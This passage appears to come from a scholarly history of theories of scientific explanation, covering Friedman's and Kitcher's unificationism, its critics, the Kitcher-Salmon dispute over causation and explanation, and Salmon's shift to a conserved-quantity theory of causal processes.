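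On this view, understanding is global because it depends on our whole picture of nature, not on some special feature of the explaining facts. This gave Friedman an answer to the old complaint that science only shifts our puzzlement elsewhere, because its basic facts are unexplained. He agreed that they are unexplained and may be as strange as those of quantum mechanics, but replied that there are fewer of them than before.

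### The trouble with counting laws

It is hard to say what counts as one law. Suppose we join the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with "and". They all follow from this long sentence, but it explains none of them. Hempel and Oppenheim had already admitted in a footnote that their model had this difficulty. Any law S is equivalent to several sentences, because if P is a consequence of S, then S is equivalent to the pair "P" and "if P, then S". So we cannot call the long sentence several laws just because it is equivalent to several sentences.

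Friedman therefore counted only sentences that are *independently acceptable*. Roughly, one sentence is acceptable independently of another if some evidence is enough to accept the first but not the second. Measurements on gases can establish the Boyle-Charles law without establishing the four-law conjunction. But our only reason to believe "if P, then S" may be that we already believe S.

Let K be the set of laws that scientists accept. A law is *K-atomic* if it is not equivalent to a pair of sentences that are each acceptable independently of it. The *K-cardinality* of a set of laws is the smallest number of K-atomic sentences that is equivalent to the whole set. A law S then explains another law if two conditions hold:

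1. The other law is one of S's independently acceptable consequences.
2. Adding S to the set of those consequences lowers the set's K-cardinality.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the laws of mechanics together count as one K-atomic law, that the four laws above are also K-atomic, and that these four are the only independently acceptable consequences of mechanics. The K-cardinality of the four is 4. Adding the laws of mechanics reduces it to 1, because the four laws follow from them. Adding the conjunction instead leaves it at 4, because the conjunction breaks up into the same four laws. So mechanics explains the four laws, but their conjunction does not.

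Kitcher showed in 1976 that this definition excludes good explanations. If a law X is equivalent to two sentences taken together, each acceptable independently of X, then both are already among X's independently acceptable consequences. They entail X, so adding X cannot reduce anything. So only K-atomic laws, which cannot be split in this way, can explain. But physicists combine two laws that rest on separate evidence, the Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics, to explain how a gas behaves when it expands without gaining or losing heat.

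Roche and Sober describe a possible repair in *Explanation = unification?*. They require that every part of the explaining sentence be needed for the derivation. We can derive Graham's law from the four-law conjunction without the other three laws, but we need both the gas law and the first law to derive the behaviour of the expanding gas.

Roche and Sober think the idea of independent acceptability itself causes a worse problem. Salmon had worried that no law is K-atomic, since "all Fs are G" splits into a claim about the Fs that are H and a claim about the Fs that are not. Friedman replied that we usually accept the two halves only because they follow from the whole, and that if someone had tested each half directly, the general law would merely summarise what we knew. Whether a law explains would then depend on how people happened to collect their evidence. Roche and Sober imagine two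 people who accept the same three laws, one of which entails the other two. The first has separate evidence for each law, but the second has evidence only for the strongest and has deduced the rest. By Friedman's definition, the strongest law explains the others for the first person and not for the second. This seems wrong, and it is especially awkward for Friedman, who had insisted that explanation be objective.

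### Kitcher's argument patterns

In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Kitcher kept Friedman's aim but counted patterns of derivation instead of laws. On his view, we understand phenomena when we see that the same form of reasoning applies to many situations that had looked different.

Kitcher defined an argument pattern in several steps. A *schematic sentence* is a sentence with some of its non-logical words replaced by dummy letters. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia" can become "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". (An allele is a variant of a gene, and an organism is homozygous for an allele if it has two copies of it.) *Filling instructions* specify what may replace each letter, here the name of an allele for A and the name of a trait for P. A *schematic argument* is a sequence of schematic sentences,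 and its *classification* specifies which of them are premises, which follow from which, and by what rules. An *argument pattern* consists of a schematic argument, its filling instructions and its classification.

Kitcher's simplest worked example is the pattern he attributed to the Mendelian genetics of 1900. The table gives a slightly shortened version, applied to an invented family of pea plants. Plants 1 and 2 are the parents of plants 3 and 4, which are crossed with each other.

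| | Schematic sentence | Filled in | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are two alleles, A (dominant) and a (recessive). | There are two alleles, R (dominant) and r (recessive). | Premise |
| 2 | AA and Aa individuals have trait P; aa individuals have trait P′. | RR and Rr plants have red flowers; rr plants have white flowers. | Premise |
| 3 | Individuals i₁, i₂, … have genotypes G₁, G₂, … | Plant 1 is RR, plant 2 is rr, and plants 3 and 4 are Rr. | Premise, with a check that it fits the traits in the pedigree |
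| 4 | An individual with alleles y and z passes y to any given offspring with probability 1/2. | The same | Premise |
| 5 | The expected distribution of genotypes in each cross is D. | Plants 1 and 2: all Rr. Plants 3 and 4: 1/4 RR, 1/2 Rr, 1/4 rr. | From 3 and 4, by the rules of probability |
| 6 | The expected distribution of traits in each cross is E. | Plants 1 and 2: all red. Plants 3 and 4: 3/4 red, 1/4 white. | From 5 and 2 |

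In the second cross, each parent passes on R or r with equal probability, so RR, Rr, rR and rr each have probability 1/4. Three of the four contain R and give red flowers. The same six lines, with different fillings, apply to pea shape or any other trait that one gene controls in this way. The pattern gives the expected proportions of red and white flowers, but not the colour of a particular plant. Kitcher accepted this limit. He thought that "in a certain sense, all explanation is deductive" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

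Geneticists later extended the pattern to traits that depend on several genes, and then to genes that tend to be inherited together because they lie on the same chromosome. Molecular biologists added steps from which line 2 could, ideally, be derived instead of assumed. Geneticists even replaced the 1/2 in line 4 with a dummy letter, because some alleles get into more than half of the offspring. After these changes it is hard to find any general law about how genes are passed on, yet geneticists still explain things. Kitcher thought that what geneticists share is the pattern. He made a similar point, which he took from Thomas Kuhn, about students who can recite Newton's laws but cannot do the exercises at the end of the chapter, because they know the theory's statements but have not learned its patterns.

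### The explanatory store

In Kitcher's theory, K contains all the statements that scientists accept at a given time, including but not limited to laws. Scientists can derive some of these statements from others in many ways. Kitcher called the set of derivations that best unifies K the *explanatory store*, E(K). For people who accept K, a derivation is an acceptable explanation if and only if it belongs to E(K). They therefore cannot judge an explanation on its own, as they could under Hempel's or Salmon's theory.

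How well a set of derivations unifies K depends on how many conclusions it yields, how few patterns it uses, and how *stringent* those patterns are. A pattern is more stringent the more it restricts the arguments that fit it. Without the stringency requirement, the best set would use only the pattern "α, therefore α", where α can be any accepted statement, because this pattern yields every statement in K even though it places almost no restrictions on arguments.

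Kitcher also required that people apply their patterns consistently. Someone who accepts a derivation of Mars's path as an explanation must accept a derivation of Venus's path that fits the same pattern, if its premises are in K.

### Shadows and spells

Kitcher used this apparatus to handle the flagpole, whose height we can deduce from its shadow but not explain by it. Scientists already have a pattern for explaining the sizes of things. In what Kitcher called *origin-and-development* explanations, they derive an object's present dimensions from the conditions in which it originated and the changes it has undergone since. For a flagpole, the premises describe what its designer intended and state that it has hardly changed since, while for a star or a mountain range they describe a longer history.

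Explaining sizes by shadows would unify less. Adding a shadow pattern to the origin-and-development pattern gives one more pattern and no new conclusions. Replacing the origin-and-development pattern with a shadow pattern keeps the number of patterns the same but gives fewer conclusions, because an object in the dark has no shadow.

An opponent can reply that even an unlit tower has a disposition to cast a shadow of a certain length if lit. But other things have such dispositions too, and they have little in common. In Kitcher's examples, a thin pane of glass would cast a shadow if coated with something opaque, a galaxy would cast one on some hypothetical surface, and the lining of an embryo's gut would cast one if unrolled and lit. To put these dispositions into one pattern, the opponent needs a predicate such as "would cast a shadow if lit, or if coated and lit, or if unrolled and lit,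 or …". Kitcher excluded such predicates by requiring the predicates in a pattern to be *projectable*. A predicate is projectable if we may reasonably use it to generalise from observed cases to new ones, as we do with "green" when we conclude that all emeralds are green. Without the long predicate, the opponent needs many patterns instead of one.

Irrelevant premises fail in the same way. Chemists derive that salt dissolves in water from the structure of the molecules and the forces between them, and their derivation applies whether or not a magician has cast a spell on the salt. A pattern that starts from the spell applies only to salt under a spell. If it replaces the chemical pattern, we can derive fewer conclusions, and if we keep both, we have one more pattern. A subtler version starts from the premise that the salt is *hexable*, meaning that someone could cast a spell on it. Everything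 is hexable, so this pattern loses no conclusions. But the clause about spells is unnecessary in every derivation, and Kitcher added a principle that we should drop such clauses.

These results depend heavily on what K contains. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, pointed out that we may know the length of a pole's shadow and the position of the sun but nothing about where the pole came from. The shadow pattern then lets us reach a conclusion we could not otherwise reach, and by Kitcher's criteria it may belong in the explanatory store. Kitcher could avoid this by considering only people who know everything relevant, but he had meant his theory to apply to the beliefs scientists actually hold.

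Kitcher's account also depends heavily on the requirement that predicates be projectable. Scientists sometimes change their minds about which predicates are projectable, and Kitcher wanted to allow this. Maxwell, for example, grouped light and electromagnetic radiation as transverse waves that travel at the same speed, although nobody had previously seen anything in common between them. To stop opponents from declaring their long predicates projectable, Kitcher required that no strong argument from existing knowledge count against the change. In the 1920s Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift would have unified many facts about rocks, fossils and ancient climates, but geologists had what looked like a compelling argument that continents cannot move. Kitcher thought this explained why the gain in unity did not persuade them.

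### Patterns against stringency

Kitcher gave no rule for weighing fewer patterns, greater stringency and more conclusions against one another. He stated only when one set of patterns is clearly better than another, for example when it yields more conclusions, has no more patterns, and its patterns are at least as stringent. He hoped that whenever two sets had different merits, a third set would combine their merits, but he admitted that he did not know whether this was true. He allowed that for some possible bodies of belief there might be no fact about which derivations explain. He thought the incomplete criteria were enough for the beliefs scientists have actually held.

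This may be too optimistic even for the flagpole. The origin-and-development pattern applies to towers, stars and embryos because it requires only some initial conditions and some later changes. The shadow pattern seems more stringent because it uses the same law of optics every time. If it is, the wider range of the origin-and-development pattern has to outweigh its looseness, and Kitcher's criteria do not determine whether it does.

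Gijsbers found a similar difficulty with accidental generalisations. Hempel had used laws to pick out explanations. Kitcher reversed this order and suggested that laws are the general premises that occur in explanatory derivations. Gijsbers imagines that all we know about a vanished town comes from a list of its inhabitants, which shows their clubs and whether they were bald. Every member of the Rotary club was bald. The pattern "X is in the Rotary; all members of the Rotary are bald; so X is bald" yields a new conclusion for every member. If the club is large enough, he argues, these conclusions outweigh the addition of one more pattern, and Kitcher's account implies that John is bald because he belongs to the Rotary. Kitcher could reply, surely rightly, that we may not project baldness from some members of a club to others. But then a judgement about projectability, rather than the amount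 of unification, separates the law from the accident, and this judgement is close to the one that Hempel could not explain.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argued that Kitcher's theory cannot account for the direction of explanation. His objection rests on a case where rival argument patterns seem to tie on all of Kitcher's criteria for unification, so it does not depend on how we weigh them.

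In Newtonian mechanics the acceleration of a planet depends on the force acting on it:

m × d²x/dt² = F(x)

If we replace t with −t, the planet's velocity changes sign but its acceleration does not, because time enters the acceleration twice and the two minus signs cancel. The equation is therefore the same in both directions of time. Using the law of gravity and the planets' masses, an astronomer can derive where the planets will be in a century from their positions and velocities today, or where they are today from their positions and velocities a century from now. Each derivation in one direction has a counterpart in the other with the same kinds of premises and the same laws, so the two patterns appear to be equally stringent and to yield equally many conclusions. Yet we think that the present state of the planets explains their future state, and not the reverse. Kitcher could require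 the premises to concern an earlier time than the conclusion, but his criteria give no reason to prefer earlier premises to later ones.

Gijsbers applied the same idea to the flagpole. He replaced the origin-and-development pattern with an *end-and-regression* pattern, which derives an object's earlier states from its final state and the changes that led to it. Neither pattern has an advantage, since the new one cannot explain final states and the old one cannot explain initial states. With the new pattern, shadows still do not explain heights, but a pole's present height explains its height when the builders put it up.

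A defender might answer that our everyday knowledge is less symmetrical than Newton's equations. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a warm room will become a puddle, but nobody can deduce the shape of the cube from the puddle. This answer helps with ice cubes but not with planets, whose past positions astronomers can calculate as easily as their future ones. The dispute has continued, and Sansom and Shields (2018), in *Asymmetry in the unificationist theory of causal explanation*, rejected some of the unificationists' defences and developed others.

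One can also accept Barnes's result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply on which fundamental physics does not distinguish the two directions, so a theory of explanation should not either. This position is coherent, and it may appeal to physicists who think that the direction of time is not part of the basic laws. But it conflicts with Kitcher's claim that the search for unity can recover our ordinary judgements about what causes what, including their direction. If he accepted the tie, he would have to give up that claim in the case of the planets. He could not break the tie by appealing to causes, because he held that causal claims rest on explanatory ones.

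## Kitcher and Salmon on explaining from the top down and from the bottom up, 1984 to 1990

Kitcher and Salmon mostly agreed about which explanations are good. Both accepted that a flagpole's height explains its shadow and not the reverse, but they gave different reasons. Salmon held that the pole causes the shadow, and that we explain the shadow by reporting this fact. Kitcher thought that we call the pole the cause because our best unified set of derivations runs from the sizes of things to their shadows. According to the chapter *The metaphysics of explanation*, they disagreed about whether explanation or causation is more fundamental. Kitcher made his fullest case in 1989, in a volume of essays he edited with Salmon.

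### What "top-down" and "bottom-up" meant

Kitcher used the labels to distinguish two starting points for a theory of explanation. A bottom-up theorist assumes that we can recognise causes in particular episodes, such as a ball breaking a window, and explains general laws by combining these results. A top-down theorist first says what it is to explain a law, uses this to decide which mechanisms are fundamental, and only then identifies causes in particular cases.

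In a 1990 paper, Salmon used the labels a little differently and counted Hempel as bottom-up. A follower of Hempel can explain why a penny conducts electricity by pointing out that it is copper, then why copper conducts by pointing out that it is a metal, and then why metals conduct by describing their electrons. Each answer is more general than the last, but we can stop at any of them and still have explained something. Kitcher thought we could not judge even the answer about copper without considering how it fits into the rest of science. Yet he listed Hempel, along with John Stuart Mill, among the empiricists who derive causal notions from explanatory ones. So Hempel agreed with Salmon that we can judge explanations one at a time, and with Kitcher that explanation comes before causation.

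The labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" do not refer to the size of things. To reduce a phenomenon, in the sense that matters here, is to explain it by the behaviour of smaller parts. Friedman's main example of unification, the derivation of the gas laws from the mechanics of molecules, is also a standard example of reduction, although unificationism is a top-down theory. Tracing causes from a bicycle's hand brake lever through the cable to the wheel gives a bottom-up explanation of how the brake works, although it mentions nothing smaller than the cable.

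Top-down explanation also differs from "downward causation", in which a whole acts on its own parts. In *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences*, Kitcher (1984) described something close to downward causation in embryos. A mutation may change the timing of reactions inside a cell, and so the cell's shape. Cells that normally touch then fail to touch, so some of them do not receive the molecules that switch on certain genes. The geometry of a tissue thus affects the chemistry inside its cells. But Salmon could trace this sequence from cause to effect as easily as Kitcher could fit it into a pattern, so the example does not favour either approach.

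### Why genes assort independently

The title of Kitcher's paper refers to the year James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. Many philosophers concluded that molecular biology would reduce classical genetics, so that biologists could explain the laws of heredity by deriving them from facts about molecules. Kitcher's main counterexample was Mendel's second law.

Suppose a plant has the alleles A and a at one place on its chromosomes, and B and b at another. According to the law, each of its sex cells has a 1/4 chance of receiving each of the combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab. This is roughly true when the two genes are on different kinds of chromosome, but not when they are close together on the same chromosome.

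Cytology, the study of cells, explains why. Before sex cells form, the chromosomes line up in matching pairs, and the members of a pair may exchange some material. The pairs then separate, and each sex cell receives one member of each pair. Which member it receives from one pair does not affect which it receives from another, so the chance of getting both A and B is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Kitcher argued that the explanation would be worse if a molecular biologist added what the chromosomes consist of and which forces move them. The division that produces sex cells belongs to a large class of processes in which paired things separate and each descendant gets one member of every pair. He called these PS-processes. If the pairs separate independently, the proportions are the same whether chemical bonds, electric forces or gravity are at work. They would be the same if someone split pairs of gloves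 between two boxes, tossing a coin for each pair. PS-processes have nothing in common at the molecular level, so a molecular derivation cannot show that taking part in such a process is why the genes follow Mendel's law.

A reductionist may answer that the molecular account seems worse only because our minds cannot cope with so much detail. Kitcher replied that a more powerful mind would also miss the shared pattern, because the derivation itself does not contain it. Even if such a mind noticed the pattern anyway, it would understand the law by noticing what the cytologist noticed, and the molecular detail would still contribute nothing.

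Kitcher accepted that molecular detail can be useful. We can ask why the pairs separate independently, and the answer is that the cell does not steer all the chromosomes from the mother to one side and all those from the father to the other. We can then ask how the cell builds the fibres that move the chromosomes, and at some point chemistry becomes relevant. But Kitcher argued that explaining a premise does not always improve the explanation that uses it.

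Kitcher's argument is a strong one against the view that smaller parts always explain better, but it does not show that explanation comes before causation. Chromosomes that pair and separate are causal processes, and Salmon could cite them too. Kitcher wrote in 1984 that his argument works equally well for people who think explaining means specifying causally relevant properties.

### Explanations without causal histories

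In 1989 Kitcher chose cases that are harder for a causal theory. One is a party trick in which someone tangles a telephone cord around a pair of scissors. There is no real knot, but anyone who does not begin with a certain twist that isn't obvious can struggle for hours. We could explain a victim's failure by listing every movement of the hands and the cord. Kitcher thought this would leave out the main point, that the topology of the cord allows only certain sequences of movements to free the scissors.

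In another case, a city's hospitals record about 1.04 boys for every girl each year for a century. The complete causal history of this ratio would include every conception and pregnancy in the city. Biologists instead point out that natural selection favours equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age. Since more boys than girls die before that age, more boys have to be born.

Kitcher saw that a causal theorist could allow explanations to describe constraints on causal processes as well as the processes themselves. This would admit both good explanations, but also the list of hand movements and the history of pregnancies. Kitcher thought it was an open question whether a theory should exclude the last two.

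Mathematics provides examples that involve no causes. A group is a set whose elements one can combine by an operation such as multiplication, subject to certain axioms. The usual axioms require an identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged (as 1 does in multiplication), and an inverse for every element. For finite sets, one can replace these requirements with the rule that division never has more than one answer, and each set of axioms then entails the other. Mathematicians still regard the usual axioms as more fundamental, and Kitcher thought this was because they also work for infinite groups. The rule about division is not enough for infinite sets. For example, the positive whole numbers under addition satisfy the corresponding rule, since subtraction never gives two answers, but they are not a group because they include neither zero nor negative numbers.

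Kitcher compared this to the flagpole, because we can derive either set of axioms from the other but only one derivation explains. If he is right, explanations can have a direction that does not come from causes. Salmon could still restrict his theory to physical events. Kitcher's theory would then cover more kinds of explanation, but it would not follow that explaining a shadow by its pole and explaining one set of axioms by another get their direction from the same source.

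### How anyone could know about causes

Kitcher's main argument for putting explanation before causation starts from the fact that we are often justified in saying that one thing caused another. It is implausible that a small child who knows nothing about causes could simply see them, even if trained observers may feel that they do. If causal knowledge rests on inference, anyone who analyzes explanation in terms of causation has to say which observations support the inference. Kitcher praised Salmon as one of the few who had tried.

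Salmon's account relied on causal processes and interactions, and Kitcher argued that these are not enough to identify an event's cause. Suppose a gust of wind cools a window and a baseball later breaks it. The window is itself a causal process connecting the gust to the break, with an interaction at each end, yet the gust had nothing to do with the break. We pick the ball as the cause because we believe the window would not have broken without the ball's momentum. Kitcher concluded that Salmon's theory really depends on such counterfactual claims and could in principle do without the processes.

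How, then, do we know the counterfactuals? Salmon had appealed to controlled experiments, and Kitcher tested this answer on a case from Patrick Maher and Richard Otte. Two billiard balls, A and B, roll across a transparent table with a lamp above it. They collide and change direction. On the floor below, their shadows meet and change direction too. We want to accept the first of these claims and reject the second:

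- If ball A had not met ball B, ball B would not have changed direction.
- If A's shadow had not met B's shadow, B's shadow would not have changed direction.

Comparing rolls in which the balls collide with rolls in which they miss seems to confirm both claims, because when the balls miss, so do the shadows, and nothing changes direction. Salmon therefore proposed a different test for the shadows. The balls collide, but a light below the table shines on part of the floor so that A's shadow disappears. B's shadow still changes direction, so the claim about shadows is false.

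Kitcher agreed that this is the right experiment, but asked how we know that it is. Suppose that someone tests the claim about the balls by removing ball A and giving ball B an equal push at the moment they would have collided. Ball B still changes direction. The experimenter has added a new cause, so we do not conclude that collisions have no effect. But Salmon's experimenter also added a second lamp. We accept the lamp and object to the push because we already know a good deal about what lamps and pushes do. Controlled experiments can therefore extend our causal knowledge, but they cannot explain how people first acquired it.

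Kitcher's own answer was that nobody builds their causal beliefs from scratch. Children absorb them as they learn to speak, from adults who learned them in the same way. In a story he admitted was fanciful, Kitcher suggested that these beliefs began when our remote ancestors tried to organise their many unconnected beliefs by deriving as many as possible from a few patterns. The patterns gave them a picture of what depends on what, which they expressed in causal language. On this view, "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation."

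The theory handles the billiard balls well. We can derive changes in a shadow from changes in the object that casts it, even when there is only one shadow. A pattern that derived these changes from meetings between shadows would apply to far fewer cases, so the theory rejects it for the same reason it rejects the pattern that derived heights from shadows. We therefore do not treat the meeting of the shadows as a cause.

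Kitcher's argument has two weaknesses. He asks Salmon to show how people could have acquired causal knowledge from scratch, but his own account of that stage is only a sketch. He conceded that he had identified problems for the causal approach without settling the matter. More seriously, even if people learned about causes by unifying their beliefs, it does not follow that causes depend on unification, just as distant stars do not depend on the light from which we learn about them. Salmon could accept that unity is often good evidence for a causal claim, as it was when Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number agreed, and still hold that the molecules existed before the measurements.

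### What if the world is not unified?

The philosopher David Lewis raised this question against all unificationists, and Kitcher replied at length. Lewis's worry was that the world might be a mess in which many unrelated factors cause things. Someone determined to unify would still produce a neat set of derivations, and it might omit some of the real causes. Kitcher set out the difficulty as a conflict between three claims:

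1. A factor helps to explain an event if and only if it appears in the derivation of that event within the best unified system.
2. Whatever helps to cause an event also helps to explain it.
3. Some factor might help to cause an event and yet be missing from the best unified system.

Salmon accepted the third claim, so he had to reject the first. He still valued unity, and in his 1984 book he wrote that there seem to be only a few fundamental causal mechanisms and that science unifies the phenomena by finding them. But on his view the number of mechanisms is a fact about the world, and it could have been large.

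Scientists often prefer one theory to another because it unifies more. Kitcher thought Salmon had to explain why a more unified theory is more likely to describe causes correctly, since on Salmon's view causes don't depend on unification and might have little in common. Kitcher didn't face this problem, because for him a mechanism counts as basic only if it belongs to the best unified system.

He therefore rejected the third claim, which required him to revise his idea of truth. Following Kant and the American philosopher Charles Peirce, he imagined science developing indefinitely under rational principles, one of which is to seek unity. On this view, correct explanations are the derivations that scientists would accept in the limit of this process, and there are no further facts about causes that they could miss. Kitcher did not claim that the world must be simple. The messier it is, the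 more patterns scientists would need in the limit.

This answer is consistent but hard to accept, because it makes whether a baseball broke a window yesterday depend on what scientists would eventually accept. It is harder still to accept if Barnes was right that unification cannot distinguish past from future in the motions of the planets. Salmon would then say that the causes have a direction our theories leave out, while Kitcher would have to say that, as far as those motions go, the causes have no direction. Salmon has a problem too, but it concerns evidence, and scientists could reduce it by finding that more unified theories have in fact done better. Kitcher's problem concerns what a causal claim means, so no discovery would remove it.

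### The balloon in the aircraft

By 1990 Salmon thought that the two approaches were compatible. In his best-known example, a friend waiting for take-off asked a boy across the aisle which way the boy's helium balloon would move when the aircraft accelerated. The boy said backwards, and the friend said forwards. The balloon moved forwards, and the friend won a miniature bottle of Scotch from a flight attendant who had bet against him.

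One explanation describes forces. As the aircraft speeds up, the rear wall of the cabin pushes on the air, so the pressure is higher at the back than at the front. Let the aircraft's acceleration be a, the balloon's volume V, its mass (with the helium) m, and the density of the air ρ. The difference in pressure pushes the balloon forwards with a force of ρVa, but the balloon needs a force of only ma to keep pace with the cabin. The balloon is lighter than the air it displaces, so m is less than ρV, and the remaining force, (ρV − m)a, drives it forwards through the cabin.

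The other explanation uses Einstein's principle of equivalence, under which an acceleration has the same effects as a gravitational field. For the passengers, the acceleration acts like a second gravitational field of strength a, pulling everything towards the back. Helium balloons rise against gravity, so this one moves towards the front.

The two explanations also give the same angle for the string. On the first, buoyancy pushes the balloon up with a force of ρVg, where g is the strength of the earth's gravity, and its weight pulls it down with a force of mg, leaving a net upward force of (ρV − m)g. Together with the forward force of (ρV − m)a, this tilts the string at an angle θ from the vertical, where tan θ = a/g. On the other explanation, the earth's gravity and the apparent backward gravity combine into one pull, which points backwards from the vertical by the same angle, and the balloon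 rises in the opposite direction. If the aircraft accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared, θ is about 14 degrees.

Salmon regarded the account of the forces as causal and the appeal to Einstein's equivalence principle as unifying. He thought both were legitimate and that the choice between them depends on the audience. The principle would not have helped the boy, for example. Salmon gave a similar pair of explanations for a baby who can shift a carriage along a smooth floor when its brakes are on, but hardly at all when they are off. One could add up all the forces between the baby and the carriage, or say that momentum is conserved and that, without the brakes, nothing links the carriage to the floor.

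Salmon concluded that there are two kinds of scientific understanding. We can fit a phenomenon into a general picture of the world, or open a "black box" and find out how it works. In terms of Railton's ideal explanatory text, some people start reading at the most general laws and others at the particular mechanisms. Salmon also mentioned a suggestion by his student Kenneth Gemes that philosophers should stop looking for a single definition of explanation and instead list the virtues that theories can have.

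Quantum mechanics shows why Salmon wanted two virtues. Measurements on two particles that are far apart can give correlated results, and experiments have ruled out the kind of local causal process that he had hoped would connect them. In 1984 he had concluded that quantum mechanics does not explain the correlations. In 1990 he said that in one sense it does, because it derives them from a few very general principles, but in another sense it does not, because it provides no causal mechanism. We can also have the causal kind of explanation without the unifying kind. If a professor knocks over a bottle of ink, we know why there is a stain on the carpet, even if we have no general theory of stains.

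### Whether the proposal settles the dispute

Salmon's proposal works well as advice about which explanations to accept, but the balloon example does not test what he and Kitcher disagreed about. Kitcher had no reason to reject the explanation by air pressure, since it follows a Newtonian pattern that applies to many other things. He and Salmon could agree that the pressure pushed the balloon forwards and still disagree about whether this is true independently of any system of derivations.

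The two explanations are also less separate than they look. The appeal to equivalence relies on the fact that balloons rise against gravity, which they do because air pressure is higher below them than above. The principle extends this known mechanism to a new situation. *"Top-Down" or "Bottom-Up"* (1998), a conference paper about explanations of E = mc², traces the contrast to a deeper distinction between two levels of theory, which goes back to Newton's work. Its argument relies on Einstein's distinction between principle theories and constructive theories. Principle theories, such as relativity, start from general principles that all processes obey, while constructive theories, such as the kinetic theory of gases, build up complex phenomena from simpler parts. According to the paper, only constructive theories can provide bottom-up explanations. This classification of physical theories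 fits the balloon example well but leaves open where causation comes from.

Salmon and Kitcher still disagreed about some particular explanations. Salmon applied his proposal to the peppered moth, whose dark form became common near Liverpool when soot blackened the trees. He thought that natural selection explains the change, that an enormously complicated account of molecules, births and deaths would also explain it, and that neither explanation is better in itself. But Kitcher had argued in 1984 that the cytological explanation of independent assortment is objectively better than the molecular one, whoever the audience is.

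They also disagreed about chance. Kitcher described a soldier, Herman, who served near atomic tests and died of cancer. In Kitcher's invented figures, exposure raised the probability of this cancer from 0.0001 to 0.02. Both philosophers thought the government was partly responsible. Salmon thought it had helped cause Herman's death. Kitcher accepted only deductive explanations, and no one can deduce Herman's cancer from his exposure. Kitcher therefore said the government had caused Herman to be at greater risk, and that the harm had occurred by bad luck.

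Kitcher also applied his claim about causes to the noble gases, such as helium and argon, which do not readily combine with other elements. Atoms bond by transferring or sharing electrons to fill their outer shells, and the outer shells of noble gases are already full. Kitcher asked what makes the full shells the mechanism, since many other things are also part of the causal history whenever argon meets another substance and does not react. He argued that we can single out the shells as the mechanism only with a general theory of bonding, which also covers the substances that do combine.

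This is plausible as an account of how chemists identify a mechanism. But the rule that noble gases form no compounds, which Kitcher stated without exceptions, is false. The chemist Neil Bartlett had found that platinum hexafluoride takes electrons from oxygen molecules. In 1962 he noticed that removing an electron from xenon takes almost the same energy, so he mixed xenon with platinum hexafluoride and obtained a solid compound. Bartlett's reasoning fits Kitcher's account, because he applied to xenon a pattern that had worked for oxygen. But the result is easier to describe in Salmon's terms, because xenon had always been able to react this way, even when the best system chemists had ruled it out. Kitcher could agree, since chemists in the limit of inquiry would accept the reaction. But he would have to add that the causal facts about xenon consist in what those chemists would accept, and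 Bartlett's experiment doesn't require that addition.

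## From marks to conserved quantities, 1989 to 1997

While Salmon was looking for common ground with Kitcher, his theory of causal processes faced counterexamples. Salmon had held that causal processes can transmit a mark and pseudo-processes cannot. In his 1989 essay, Kitcher described shadows that transmit marks and ordinary objects that, strictly speaking, cannot. Salmon gave up the mark criterion in 1994 and adopted one based on quantities that physics conserves, such as momentum and electric charge.

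### Shadows that carry marks

In one of Kitcher's cases, a car scrapes a wall. The car stays scratched, and its shadow keeps the new property of being the shadow of a scratched car. Salmon replied that instruments must be able to detect a mark by examining the process itself, and no instrument pointed only at the shadow could detect the scratch. The same reply seems to answer a more general objection. Whenever two paths through space and time cross, each acquires the lasting property of having crossed the other. If that property counted as a mark, every crossing, even of two shadows, would be a causal interaction.

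Other cases do not depend on contrived properties. In one, a vehicle on skis slides across an ice rink and casts a shadow on the ice. Someone throws an object so that it lands across the shadow's edge and then slides at exactly the shadow's speed. The object changes the shadow's outline where it lies, and the change lasts without any further push because inertia keeps the object level with the vehicle. The shadow would have kept its old outline if the object had missed it. The shadow therefore meets all of Salmon's conditions for transmitting a mark.

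This takes a remarkable coincidence of speeds, as Kitcher pointed out. But a definition of causal processes should never count a shadow as one, and in 1997 Salmon described a case that needs no coincidence. A truck hits an overhanging branch, which permanently dents its roof. The truck's shadow has a different shape from then on, and it would have kept its old shape if the truck had missed the branch.

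Ordinary objects have the opposite problem, because a mark has to last without further interactions and everyday things interact constantly. A child can carry a smudge on one cheek for an hour, but has to keep breathing to stay alive, and breathing is an interaction. Salmon could not ignore breathing as irrelevant and count only relevant interactions, such as a shower of rain that washes the smudge away, because "relevant" here means causally relevant, and he was trying to explain causal notions without assuming any.

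Kitcher objected that explanation in Salmon's theory depends mainly on counterfactuals, and his objection applies even when a batter hits a ball through a window. We accept that without the bat, the ball's momentum would have been different, and still different when it reached the window, so the glass would not have broken. Once we accept this, the ball's flight seems to add little to the explanation.

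Kitcher also imagined a time traveller who eats a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, vanishes, and reappears much later with the sandwich in his stomach. Eating the sandwich caused it to be there, although no continuous process connects the two events. This example is less troubling for Salmon, who wanted to describe causation in the actual world, not in every imaginable world. The chain of claims about the ball is harder to dismiss because it concerns the kind of case he designed his theory to cover.

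### Conserved quantities

Salmon came to think that he had been wrong to define causal processes by their ability to transmit marks. A process has this ability because it is already transmitting something else. Marks remain useful for finding causal processes, as when a scientist follows a radioactive tracer.

The philosopher Phil Dowe had suggested what the something else might be. In *Wesley Salmon's Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory* (1992), he argued that Salmon's theory was circular and vague, that its statistical forks did not do their job, and that Salmon had not shown that it avoided the hidden powers Hume warned against. He replaced it with two definitions:

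- A causal process is the world-line of an object that has a conserved quantity.
- A causal interaction is a crossing of world-lines at which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

An object's world-line is its path through space and time. Conserved quantities, such as mass-energy, momentum and electric charge, have totals that stay constant in a closed system. In an exchange, at least one incoming and one outgoing process change their share of the quantity while the total stays the same. The number of processes can also change, so the definition covers a hen laying an egg and a snake swallowing a mouse, cases Salmon could not handle in 1984.

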